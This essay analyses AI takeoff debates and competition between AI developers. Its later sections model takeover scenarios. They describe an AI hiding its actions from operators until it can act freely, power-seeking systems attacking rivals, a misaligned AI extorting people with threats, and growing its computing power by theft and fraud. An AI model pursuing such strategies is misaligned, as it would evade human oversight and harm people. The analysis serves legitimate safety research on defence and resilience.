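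Hanson has kept to this view. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Luke Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson compares the local explosion to "a super-villain comic book plot" and says that the overall architecture of AI systems had mattered only modestly in 60 years of research. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he describes even an insect's intelligence as largely the ability to do many small things reliably in complicated surroundings.

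Hanson's *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) lists three rare things: very sudden technical advances, techniques that improve many abilities at once, and powerful techniques that one project keeps secret for a long time. A local explosion would presumably need all three. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.1%. But a commenter objects that the ability to self-improve would itself make progress sudden. If a broadly useful technique had a 50% chance of also being sudden, the combined chance would rise to 0.5%.

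### Yudkowsky's case for a local explosion

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of factors but thought it left out recursion, the speed at which a competitor's output improves the competitor. Ordinary inventions don't change the inventor's brain, but an AI that improved its own program would use a better mind to look for the next improvement. Hanson answered that economies are full of such loops. Cheaper transport, for example, allows larger markets and more specialised firms, which then improve transport. These loops rarely cause runaway growth because people make the easiest improvements first.

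Whether returns to research exceed the growing difficulty of ideas matters for one system and for many, but it doesn't settle whether the gains would stay in one place. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked why the leading country doesn't keep getting further ahead if knowledge makes it easier to find more knowledge. The reason is that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already discovered. Early humans, by contrast, pulled away from chimpanzees because genetic improvements in one species didn't reach the other.

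Yudkowsky expected improvements in AI to behave more like the genes. Two AI systems that each learn what an apple is may store the knowledge in different forms, so neither can simply copy it from the other. A change to one system's code may be useless in a system with a different design. Someone who finds a very powerful technique may also not want to sell it. In Yudkowsky's deliberately extreme example, a trick gives its owner superintelligence within five seconds, and no buyer could offer more than the owner would gain by keeping it secret for that long.

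Most discoveries are worth more sold than kept private. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* gives the example of a novelist, who earns far more by selling copies of a book than by keeping the only one. An AI company has a less clear incentive to sell, since selling a training method to a rival brings in money but also helps the rival win customers.

Yudkowsky also thought the whole process could be very fast. When Hanson doubted that an AI could go from unnoticed to dominant within weeks, Yudkowsky replied that a 2-gigahertz processor can perform about 10^15 sequential operations in a week. But operations are a poor measure of research time if each new generation of AI has to wait for a training run.

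Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms. In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky conceded that this, together with Hanson's argument about standards, made a shared takeoff seem "not completely unthinkable".

### How deep learning turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about 15 years after the debate, compares the two men's predictions with what happened and rates Hanson's as slightly more accurate. The table covers the review's main subjects.

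| Subject | Hanson | Yudkowsky | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a database of hand-written facts | Promising | Almost worthless | Systems that learn from data overtook it |
| Copies of human brains on computers | Slightly more likely than AI to come first | AI would come first | AI came first |
| AI designs | Would converge, so advances would spread | Too varied for advances to spread | Most developers adopted the transformer |
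| Computing power | Very important | Much less important than algorithms | Developers used vastly more of it |
| Knowledge people had built up | Essential | Largely replaceable by a better design | Language models learn from human writing, but AlphaGo Zero mastered the game of Go without human games |

Some of the disagreement was about how general a single AI would be. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to expect many specialised systems that could match human abilities only as a group. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to do biology research at a human level would need a mind that could learn many other jobs too. One commenter on the review reasonably says Yudkowsky had the clearly better argument here, since one model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions.

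The review calls Hanson the clear winner on whether AI systems can share what they have learned. Developers can adapt a language model to handle images, and merge two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights. Another commenter disagrees, pointing out that language models can't usefully exchange their internal representations and that developers mostly retrain from scratch. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second weakens Hanson's position less than it seems to, because a developer can still copy a published method or train its model on another model's answers, even if the two models store knowledge differently.

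The review's conclusion about computing power is less certain now than when it appeared. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with its training compute, release date and developer. For the best models, computing power accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. But their data stop in early 2025, and Kaplan has since given better algorithms most of the credit for recent progress. Even so, finding better algorithms takes a lot of computing power, so Yudkowsky's picture of a breakthrough on a desktop computer still looks wrong.

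Mertens and colleagues also tried to separate shared ideas from private ones. Because of progress common to all developers, a model from late 2024 needed 7.5 times less computing power than one from early 2023 to get the same score. Private know-how mattered too, since some developers of smaller models were up to 61 times as efficient as others. That figure may overstate the role of know-how, because a developer whose training data happened to suit the test would also look efficient. Still, the study is decent evidence that developers gained from one another's work and kept some advantages to themselves.

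### Large insights that spread

Hanson expected thousands of small insights. Yudkowsky thought about ten large ones, or possibly only one or two, might be enough to take AI past human ability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* favours Hanson, partly because OpenAI's Sam Altman described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. The experiments on older designs in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) support Yudkowsky's view instead. They can account for a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023. Replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7. Those two changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

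Most of the other changes gave less than a twofold gain each, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects that Gundlach and colleagues measured in small models gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. So a community that collects many small improvements may gain less than the product of their separate effects.

The figures for 2023 are extrapolations, because the largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. The results also leave out better selection of training data, which may well consist of many small improvements. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats the change in the balance of model size and data as correcting a single mistake. That is hardly the kind of deep insight Yudkowsky had in mind, and the transformer is a much better example.

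But Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and other companies built their own models with it, so its inventors didn't gain a lasting lead. Its advantage over the LSTM also grows with scale, so a small project that had kept it secret would have gained much less than a large one. The history of language models therefore supports Yudkowsky on how concentrated the important insights are and Hanson on how they spread. One system could outrun the rest through a large insight only if its developer kept the insight private and had enough computing power to use it.

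Past openness may be a poor guide to the future. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that leading companies may stop their innovations from spreading by keeping data or methods secret. Some innovations may also fail to spread because they work only with one company's models, hardware and agent software. Hanson's argument needs usable ideas to flow steadily between developers, and the larger an insight is, the more it matters if a developer withholds it.

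### Whether intelligence belongs to societies

The writer Magnus Vinding makes a broader argument against a single dominant AI. *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (Sotala, 2017) summarizes his view that the intelligence we care about is the ability to achieve goals, and that most of this ability comes from tools, language and institutions. Thirty people with no inherited knowledge would no more dominate the Earth than thirty chimpanzees would. An AI that merely matched one person would therefore be far weaker than human society, and its easiest route to greater power would be to cooperate. Vinding adds that much of the knowledge that runs the economy, such as how to handle the controls on an oil rig, is not written down.

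The comparison with chimpanzees is good evidence that people depend on accumulated culture, but weaker evidence about AI, which starts with much of that culture in its training data. Sotala also doubts that unwritten knowledge would protect people for long. Much of it is pattern recognition, which machine learning does well, and companies can install sensors or reorganise their work to suit the software. Amazon, for instance, arranged its warehouses using an algorithm whose logic made little sense to the workers. The argument is strongest for physical work, where an AI may have to wait for factories and experiments even if it learns quickly.

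Sotala also discusses J. Storrs Hall's economic version of the argument. While one AI improves itself, the rest of the economy improves too, so the AI does better by specialising and buying everything else it needs. But in Hall's scenario, a community of AI systems grows from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling roughly every seven months. If its members think a thousand times as fast as people, an hour spent waiting for a person feels like six weeks, so they would mostly deal with one another. Trade could then make the collective very powerful while leaving people out.

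Eric Drexler's argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) relies less on analogy, because it starts from how engineers develop AI. In his model, which he calls "comprehensive AI services", developers use AI tools to automate AI research, including the making of new tools. Improvement then happens across the whole development process, and no agent has to rewrite itself. Eventually the services could cover nearly every task, with no single agent in charge.

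Part of this has come true, since developers now use models to write code and produce training data for later models. But in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler acknowledges having expected specialised systems, whereas one general technology turned out to provide many services. Drexler also grants that general agents may be easier to build than the 2019 report suggested. Drexler's model is little help in predicting whether many owners would outrun one, because a single company could own all the services and direct them towards its own research.

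Evans and colleagues go further and call the idea of a single self-improving mind "almost certainly wrong". They describe earlier leaps in intelligence as new forms of social organisation. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let each generation build on the last, and writing and law let institutions do things that no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without knowing what role the accounts played in the wider economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents.

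Evans and colleagues' direct evidence about AI is the study of reasoning models that produce something like a conversation inside a single model. The rest of their argument is an analogy with human societies, which may not apply to AI. People needed societies partly because they can't enlarge or copy their brains, but developers can enlarge or copy an AI. Evans and colleagues point out that agents can also split into copies, divide up a problem and recombine their results. That may well be social thinking, but if one operator directs all the copies, it is also a way for a single system to grow.

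### When trading with a weaker system pays

Two AI systems can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose system A can run 6 tests or prepare 6 datasets in a day, while system B can run 1 test or prepare 3 datasets. Both owners need tests and datasets, so without trade each system spends half its day on tests and half on datasets.

| Arrangement | Tests per day | Datasets per day |
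|---|---|---|
| A and B each split their time evenly | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| B makes only datasets, A makes 1.5 and spends the rest of its day on tests | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B's hardware runs a copy of A, and both copies split their time evenly | 6 | 6 |

Specialising yields an extra test a day because A gives up one test to make a dataset, while B gives up only a third of a test. Economists call this B's comparative advantage in datasets. Both owners gain if B trades each dataset for more than a third of a test but less than one. If B trades 1.5 datasets for one test, for instance, each owner ends up with half a test more per day than before.

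As the last row shows, if B's owner can replace B with a copy of A, the same hardware produces 1.5 more tests and 1.5 more datasets a day than specialising did. The two systems are then identical, so neither has a comparative advantage. Trade with a weaker system therefore helps only while its owner can't run the stronger system on the same hardware. This may be because A's owner refuses to license A, B's chips don't suit it, or B's owner doesn't trust it.

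The case for trade is stronger when each system is best at something. If B could prepare 8 datasets a day, it would be best to use B for datasets and A for tests. But one company with the rights to both models could divide the work the same way without trading. The example is therefore a reason to keep different kinds of AI, but only a weaker reason to expect many owners to outrun one.

Unlike B, a human brain can't run a copy of A, so in principle comparative advantage would always leave people something useful to sell. Yudkowsky replied that the same theory implies there should be no unemployment. In practice, employers have to train people, supervise them and check their work, and those costs can exceed the gain from hiring them.

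### Markets and central direction

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if people can buy whatever they need in markets. He answered that using a market has costs, such as finding a seller, agreeing on a price and enforcing the contract. A firm avoids these costs by telling its employees what to do, but it gets harder to manage as it takes on more activities. It therefore tends to grow until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it. The same comparison helps predict whether AI research will happen mostly within one organisation or across many.

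The need for secrecy is probably the biggest obstacle to trading research ideas. A buyer can't judge an idea without seeing it, but has less reason to pay after seeing it. Developers can avoid this problem by selling access to a finished model and keeping the method private, but rivals may use the model for their own research.

*Verification* can cancel the whole gain from trade. In the example, A gives up a full test to make a dataset and B gives up a third of a test, so trading saves two-thirds of a test per dataset. If A has to give up more than that to check for errors or deliberate tampering, it should make its own. Trade is therefore easiest in things that a buyer can check with little work, such as computer-checked proofs.

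As progress speeds up, time spent bargaining over a technique uses up more of its value. If a technique would put its buyer three months ahead and negotiations take two months, most of the benefit is gone before the buyer can use it.

Central direction avoids most of these problems. A company can give all its copies of a model a new method at once, without agreeing on a price or worrying that the copies will sell it. Yudkowsky argues that a single mind wouldn't plausibly have the poor incentives and organisational problems that slow human economies. The main drawback is that a wrong decision at the top affects the whole system, whereas an independent rival might still try an idea that the director rejected. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* also considers whether slow internal communication would force a very large AI to split into parts with their own goals. Yudkowsky doubts this,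 noting that whole brains and insect colonies don't seem to have the problem.

AI could also make trade easier. Yudkowsky's report suggests that computer-based minds might coordinate by reading one another's source code, which would let them verify promises in a way that people can't. But a developer that lets a rival inspect its system may give away the secrets it was trying to sell. Central direction therefore seems better for core research, while trade makes more sense for chips, finished services and results that are easy to check.

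To reduce secrecy, Hanson proposed that developers own shares in one another. A developer that owned part of its rivals would lose less by helping them, so it would have less reason to keep its ideas secret. This would work only if the winner had to honour the shares. An AI project strong enough to ignore courts and contracts could keep everything, so the arrangement is least reliable in the case Yudkowsky feared.

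## Whether the front-runner pulls away from the rest

A developer that stays a fixed time behind the leader falls further behind in capability as progress speeds up. If efficiency grows by a factor of G each year, a rival t years behind trails by a factor of G^t. A three-month lag puts the rival behind by a factor of 1.8 when efficiency grows tenfold a year, 5.6 when it grows a thousandfold and 32 when it grows a millionfold.

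A lead in efficiency may not bring an equal lead in power. At tenfold growth, a rival with twice as many chips could run as many AI researchers as the leader, but at millionfold growth it would need 32 times as many chips, which no rival is likely to have. Even then, if λ is 0.5, having 32 times as many researchers speeds up research only about 5.7 times, so the leader gains most if it can use its efficiency to build more capable systems rather than just run more copies.

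### When copying closes the gap

Spillovers from the leader's research shorten a rival's lag. Suppose the leader's own research widens its lead by one doubling a year, while the rival copies enough to halve whatever gap, in doublings, existed at the start of the year. A rival that begins six doublings behind (a factor of 64) is four behind after one year, three after two and 2.5 after three. A rival that begins level is one doubling behind after a year, then 1.5, then 1.75. Both gaps approach two doublings, a factor of four, because copying narrows any larger gap faster than the leader's research widens it.

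If research instead runs ten times as fast, the leader gains ten doublings a year. If copying also runs ten times as fast, the gap still settles at a factor of four. But if copying stays at its old speed, the gap settles at 20 doublings, or about a millionfold. A faster takeoff therefore favours the leader only if copying speeds up less than research.

Some ways of catching up with the leader should get faster as AI improves. A rival can use AI to work out a published method, or train its own model on the leader's answers. Hiring the leader's staff, however, takes about as long as it always did. Outsiders often find it hard to tell which route a follower took. 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was undoubtedly competitive but that it was too early to judge where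 its technology came from.

### Decisive advantage and the slightly worse AI

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom asked when the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, one "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". His answer depends on how the project's head start compares with the length of the takeoff, the time AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts days and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader finishes before the rival begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. In between, either could happen. A leader that got far enough ahead could stop anyone else from catching up.

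Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, doubts that the leader would be so far ahead. He argues that a slightly worse AI is easier to build than the best one, so somebody will build it first. It would make growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the best AI would. The best system would then arrive in a world that weaker systems had already transformed, so its effects would come as little surprise. Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement and expects AI that is mediocre at it to come before AI that is great at it.

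Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first but denies that it has to matter much. In a written exchange with Christiano in 2021, he pointed out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the same pile could almost do so, but it was of little use in that state. Small differences in ability can also cause large differences in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95% of its actions from its operators has a reason to wait, and it gains a reason to act once it can hide all of them.

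Yudkowsky relies most on a biological comparison, in which a modest change to a brain like a chimpanzee's produced a species that builds nuclear plants. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so an easy improvement could go unused for millions of years, whereas AI companies are looking for such improvements. This is a good reply, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes from it that the chimpanzee comparison shouldn't carry much weight. It also notes that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

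Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI resembles a single invention or a whole industry. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed the game of Go, where DeepMind's programs improved very suddenly. Christiano estimated that the best of them were about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, after first estimating five or six, but he attributed the jump to how little anyone had previously invested in Go. Nuclear weapons were the most extreme example of a sudden advance with large consequences that he found plausible. Even then, the country that developed them already accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

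AI now looks much more like an industry than computer Go did. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. With so much being spent to find improvements, a small project is unlikely to find a large one that everyone else has missed. This is weaker evidence against a jump by one of the biggest spenders, and it can't rule out a threshold that no system has reached yet.

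Christiano's argument also has a gap when applied to leads. The slightly worse AI that came first may be the leader's own model from three months earlier rather than a rival's.

### How a gradual takeoff could still have one winner

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) starts from Christiano's picture of an Industrial Revolution that runs 10 to 100 times as fast, and argues that one project could still dominate. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thinks that several times in the last 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a 30-year lead shrinks to between three years and about four months, and technology companies often have leads of that size. Kokotajlo put the chance at 30% or more that one project could gain a decisive advantage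 even in such a gradual takeoff.

Kokotajlo argues that a leading project could pull away by keeping its discoveries private and combining them with everything the others publish. It would not have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, as the usual objection claims. Faster research also wouldn't necessarily make secrets leak faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still made its first bomb four years after the United States did. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but secrets leak more easily from a whole economy than from one company.

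The historical claim is hard to test because Germany's army of 1939, if moved back to 1910, would have lost the foreign suppliers and trade it depended on. A leading AI company likewise depends on chips that others make. A worse problem, which Kokotajlo found and described in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, is that the argument treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time.

Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, but the distance between them grows. Similarly, if every AI project keeps its ideas to itself, a follower on the same path as the leader stays a fixed time behind while the gap in capability widens. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, however, most of what speeds it up also speeds up the follower. The capability gap then grows only slightly, and the time lag shrinks a great deal.

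To illustrate the mistake with invented numbers, suppose the leader has 300 private ideas and its rivals gain 100 ideas a year, so its lead is three years. If everyone starts to innovate ten times as fast, the rivals will gain 300 ideas in less than four months. On Kokotajlo's account, the lead needed for dominance also shrinks, from 30 years to three. But that lead equals 3,000 ideas both before and after the speed-up, and the leader still has only 300. A general speed-up can't turn an ordinary lead into a decisive one unless the leader produces a large share of the new ideas.

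Kokotajlo concluded that a decisive advantage is less likely the more widely progress is spread, but still thought it possible. Kokotajlo thought a single company could probably gain one if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead of other countries and eventually win a war easily, and was sceptical mainly about companies. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't need to fight a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying and activism.

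### Lag, attack and defence

A lead is decisive only if its holder can use it in time. In their draft *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider two power-seeking AI systems, one of which starts first. Three lengths of time settle the outcome: the second system's lag, the time the first needs to prepare and carry out an attack that would permanently disable the second, and the time the second needs to prepare a defence. The first system ends up alone if

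attack time < lag + defence time

The length of the takeoff doesn't affect the result, because both systems have to go through it. This seems to contradict Bostrom, but it follows from the simplifying assumptions that takeoff takes equally long for both systems and that the time needed for an attack is fixed. In practice, a leader whose efficiency grew a millionfold a year could probably prepare an attack much faster if it waited another month.

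Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let each of the three times vary around an average. If the average lag is 60 days, the attack time 6 days and the defence time 3 days, the first system almost certainly wins. If the averages are 15, 30 and 3 days, its chance of winning is about 0.3%. (The draft gives no units, so days are only an example.) The 0.3% figure is less certain than it looks, because it assumes that we know the attack time to within a few days. If the standard deviation of the attack time is 15 days instead of 3, the chance rises to about 22%.

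The draft then lets the systems choose whether to attack. A leader that loses little by failing will attack even when its chance of success is small, so the threat of retaliation or lost trade can help deter it. More rivals also discourage an attack. If a leader has a 90% chance against each rival and the outcomes are independent, it has a 73% chance of beating all three of three rivals and a 35% chance of beating all ten of ten. The outcomes might well not be independent, since one attack could exploit a flaw that all the rivals share. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead has another reason to defend rather than attack, because a hidden rival may be about to attack first.

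### When research groups amplify one another

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, takes up an earlier stage, when developers are still improving their systems, and asks whether a small gain in capability grows or fades as it goes round the loop. The answer depends on a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease:

R = χ · a / σ

Here a is how much a small gain in capability could raise the productivity of research, χ is the fraction of that effect that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how much harder research becomes after the same gain. Suppose a 1% gain could make research 1.5% more productive, 80% of that effect survives, and research becomes 1% harder. R is then 1.5 × 0.8 / 1 = 1.2, so small gains grow. This R is different from the returns to software research (r), though both compare feedback with the growing difficulty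 of finding ideas. In the basic model, spending more money or hiring more researchers speeds up progress without changing R.

The time between generations, τ, is how long an improvement takes to lead to better research, and it limits how fast a gain can grow. Each trip round this loop multiplies a gain by at most R, so the growth rate can't exceed ln(R)/τ, however fast research runs. With R at 1.2, a gain can grow by at most 44% a year if the loop takes six months, and about ninefold a year if it takes one month.

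The same equation applies to two developers on the same path when one is slightly ahead, because the gap between them is a small difference in capability. Without copying, the gap widens when R is above 1 and narrows when R is below 1. The leader also reaches the harder problems first. In Burtsev's model, R eventually falls below 1 as a research approach nears its limits. Followers could then catch up until someone found a new approach.

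Burtsev then considers several developers that share improvements. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number (R) of 0.8 from their own work, and each also gets 0.3 from the other's improvements. Gains would fade if either company worked alone, but they grow when the two share because the combined R is 1.1. If one company stops sharing, the combined R falls back to 0.8, even though that company can still read everything the other publishes, because the pair amplifies gains only when improvements flow in both directions.

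Three simulated scenarios show how this might affect the pace. Each ends when the first developer reaches an assumed level of superintelligence.

| Scenario | Research effort | Delay in the loop | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

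In the simulation, open exchange has the least research effort and the shortest final stage. But Burtsev chose the strength of the connections for illustration, and nobody has measured how much one AI company's progress raises another's. The simulation therefore shows that a group could amplify gains that no member could amplify alone, but not that today's companies do so. It also suggests a drawback to openness, since the exchange that keeps rivals close together may bring superintelligence sooner.

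### How large the gaps were in late 2026

The leading companies have similar public scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169. About a week later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, placed Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the index, so OpenAI had roughly caught up.

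Cunningham and colleagues use a figure of 4.5 points for each doubling of efficiency. At that rate, a five-point lead corresponds to about 2.2 times the efficiency, or about four months of progress if effective compute grows tenfold a year. OpenAI can't have done four months of work in the week between the releases. It must have started its new model long before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so the time between the releases is a poor measure of how far apart the companies' research was.

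The order also changes from test to test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra just behind Fable 5.2, whereas *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks it first overall but reports that it is weak at software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* describes a similar split between the previous pair of models, with GPT-6 Astra setting a record in mathematics but trailing Claude Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. If different companies lead in different skills, each has something to gain from the others, but a lead in the skills that AI research needs could matter more than a lead in all the other skills.

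Models with open weights are further behind. On a cybersecurity version of the index, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. With tenfold growth a year, a six-month lag is a gap of about 3 times. With thousandfold growth, it is about 32 times. The estimate covers only cybersecurity, and some scores come from only a few tests.

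Computing power is much more concentrated than capability. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Of the two leading American companies, Anthropic has been increasing its spending on computing fourfold a year and OpenAI threefold. If both rates continued, Anthropic's spending would take about 2.4 years to double relative to OpenAI's. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* that Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the two companies together to control most of the world's usable AI computing power by 2028. His forecast depends on purchases and construction that haven't happened yet.

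Companies' positions can change quickly, as Google's did this year. In July, 台灣產經新聞網 reported SemiAnalysis's finding that Google had fallen to fifth place. Google had agreed to lease up to a million of its chips to Anthropic with no right to take them back, which left less computing power for its own models. The senior researchers Noam Shazeer and John Jumper had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet in October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored within three points of the best models on the Epoch index. A company with Google's resources could recover in months, though a smaller one might not.

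These comparisons all use released models, but companies have better ones they haven't released. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported in November that a research system had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a quantum conjecture from 2008. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners about two weeks before releasing it to the public. If every company holds its models back for the same length of time, public scores still give the right lag. If the leader holds its best model back three months longer than its rivals do, its lead is three months larger than it looks, which is a factor of 1.8 if growth is tenfold a year and 5.6 if it is a thousandfold. Nobody outside the companies has compared their unreleased models, so the gap may be larger than public scores suggest, or there may be none.

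### Whether followers could pool their research

Followers who pooled their work could overtake a leader if together they did more research than the leader. Suppose the leader does 40% of the world's research and the followers do 60%. If λ is 0.5 and the followers work as one team, they progress about 1.2 times as fast as the leader. Starting six months behind a leader that improves tenfold a year, they would need a little over two years to catch up. They would stop catching up if the leader's pace rose by more than about a fifth in the meantime, which is a real danger if a more capable system speeds up its owner's research.

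The followers would also have to keep their results from the leader. Suppose two followers, like the companies in the earlier example, each have 0.8 from their own work and 0.3 from the other's, while a leader has 0.8 from its own work, reads both followers' results and shares nothing. In Burtsev's equations, with equal research speeds and difficulty, the followers' exchange drives everyone's progress, and the leader's gains settle at twice each follower's. If the followers withhold their results from the leader, their gains keep growing and the leader's fade.

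Kokotajlo expected such a pool to be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. The events of 2026 suggest that a follower can also often earn more by helping the leader than by helping another follower. Google supplied chips to Anthropic and lost two of its best-known researchers to the companies ahead of it. Competition law might also forbid some kinds of pooling, and a pool of American and Chinese companies would need two rival governments to agree. If Patel is right about 2028, the companies outside the top two will together have less than half of the world's usable AI computing power. That could still be more than either of the top two has alone, but a pool would probably need most of the other companies to join.

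A successful pool would not necessarily spread power more widely. As Kokotajlo points out, a coalition that shares all its research is in effect another project, and it could gain a decisive advantage of its own. Whether its members could still check one another would depend on whether each kept its own models and chips or handed them to a common authority.

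## Whether aligned systems could hold back a misaligned one

People who expect AI systems to keep one another in check usually reason in four steps:

1. Most capable AI systems are aligned.
2. Those systems, and the people they work for, control most of the world's computing power, money and equipment.
3. In a conflict, the side with more resources wins.
4. Therefore a misaligned system that tries to take power will fail.

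Even if the first premise is true, the second can still be false if the misaligned system has pulled far ahead of the rest. The third premise is the most doubtful. Small groups have often badly damaged much richer opponents, though they have rarely gone on to rule them.

### What a defence would involve

A misaligned system would need computers to run on, ways of acting in the world, and enough time before anyone stopped it. Aligned systems could interfere with all of these. Before an attack, they could search software for flaws and help people fix them. During one, they could look for signs of intrusion, such as a data centre doing more work than its customers have paid for. Once the aligned systems had found the intruder, owners could switch off the machines it was using and banks could freeze its accounts. Backups and spare equipment would help people recover from the damage.

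Defenses against a misaligned system can work even if no single measure is reliable. If the system must complete five steps, and defenders have an independent 30% chance of noticing each one, it has only a 17% chance of finishing unnoticed. But defenders also have to act on what they notice, and a hospital may hesitate to switch off software that its patients depend on. The system is easiest to stop while it runs only on its developer's machines, because one company can shut it down.

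Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, argues that the odds in a confrontation between aligned and misaligned systems aren't fixed, and that making the world more resilient might be more tractable than alignment. Resilience is also useful whoever the attacker is. For example, a tested backup works equally well after an attack by criminals, a government or an AI.

### Copying the other side's strategy

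In 2019, Paul Christiano made the best-known argument that resources decide the outcome. Suppose a misaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources, and people with aligned AI hold the other 99%, split evenly among 99 groups so that each has as much as the misaligned AI. If every group can do whatever the misaligned AI does, each should do equally well on average, and people should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future.

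Whether aligned systems could hold back a misaligned one depends on what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. It says that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources has an equally effective one. The influence has to be flexible, meaning people can gain it now and decide later how to use it. The name comes from an argument in game theory about games where an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

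Even if the assumption is true, the misaligned AI keeps its 1%. The argument is about holding on to a share of the future, and containing the misaligned AI would take more than that.

Christiano also listed many ways the assumption could fail. Some goals may be easier to build into an AI than others, since a computer can check whether a system made money but not whether it improved people's lives. Institutions and alliances may also form more easily around simple goals. People have to stay alive and keep thinking clearly to decide what they want, and an AI with fixed goals doesn't. It may also be able to persuade people to change their values without being open to persuasion itself. Some people may not compete, either because they care little about the distant future or because they mistakenly hand their resources to a misaligned AI.

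Threats are another exception, because the argument assumes that whatever one side loses, the other gains. Suppose a misaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources demands another 5%, and threatens an action with a 10% chance of destroying everything. If people refuse and it carries out the threat, they lose 9.9% of the world's resources on average, which is worse than giving up the 5%. The AI loses only 0.1% on average. Having more resources is a weakness in this example. People can't copy the AI's strategy, because they would be risking 9.9% to win at most 1%. They might still be wise to refuse, since giving in invites more demands.

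Strategies that depend on secrecy are also hard to copy. If a hidden system is preparing a surprise attack, its opponents can't prepare one in return, because they don't know the system exists. They can only take precautions that work against an unknown enemy.

### Defenders who have to obey the law

A misaligned system that starts with a small share of the world's resources could gain a large share if it grows faster than everyone else. Suppose it starts with 0.1% of the world's computing power and doubles that amount every month by theft and fraud, while everyone else's computing power doubles once a year. After ten months it would have more than a third of the total. If both grew at the same rate, its share would stay at 0.1%.

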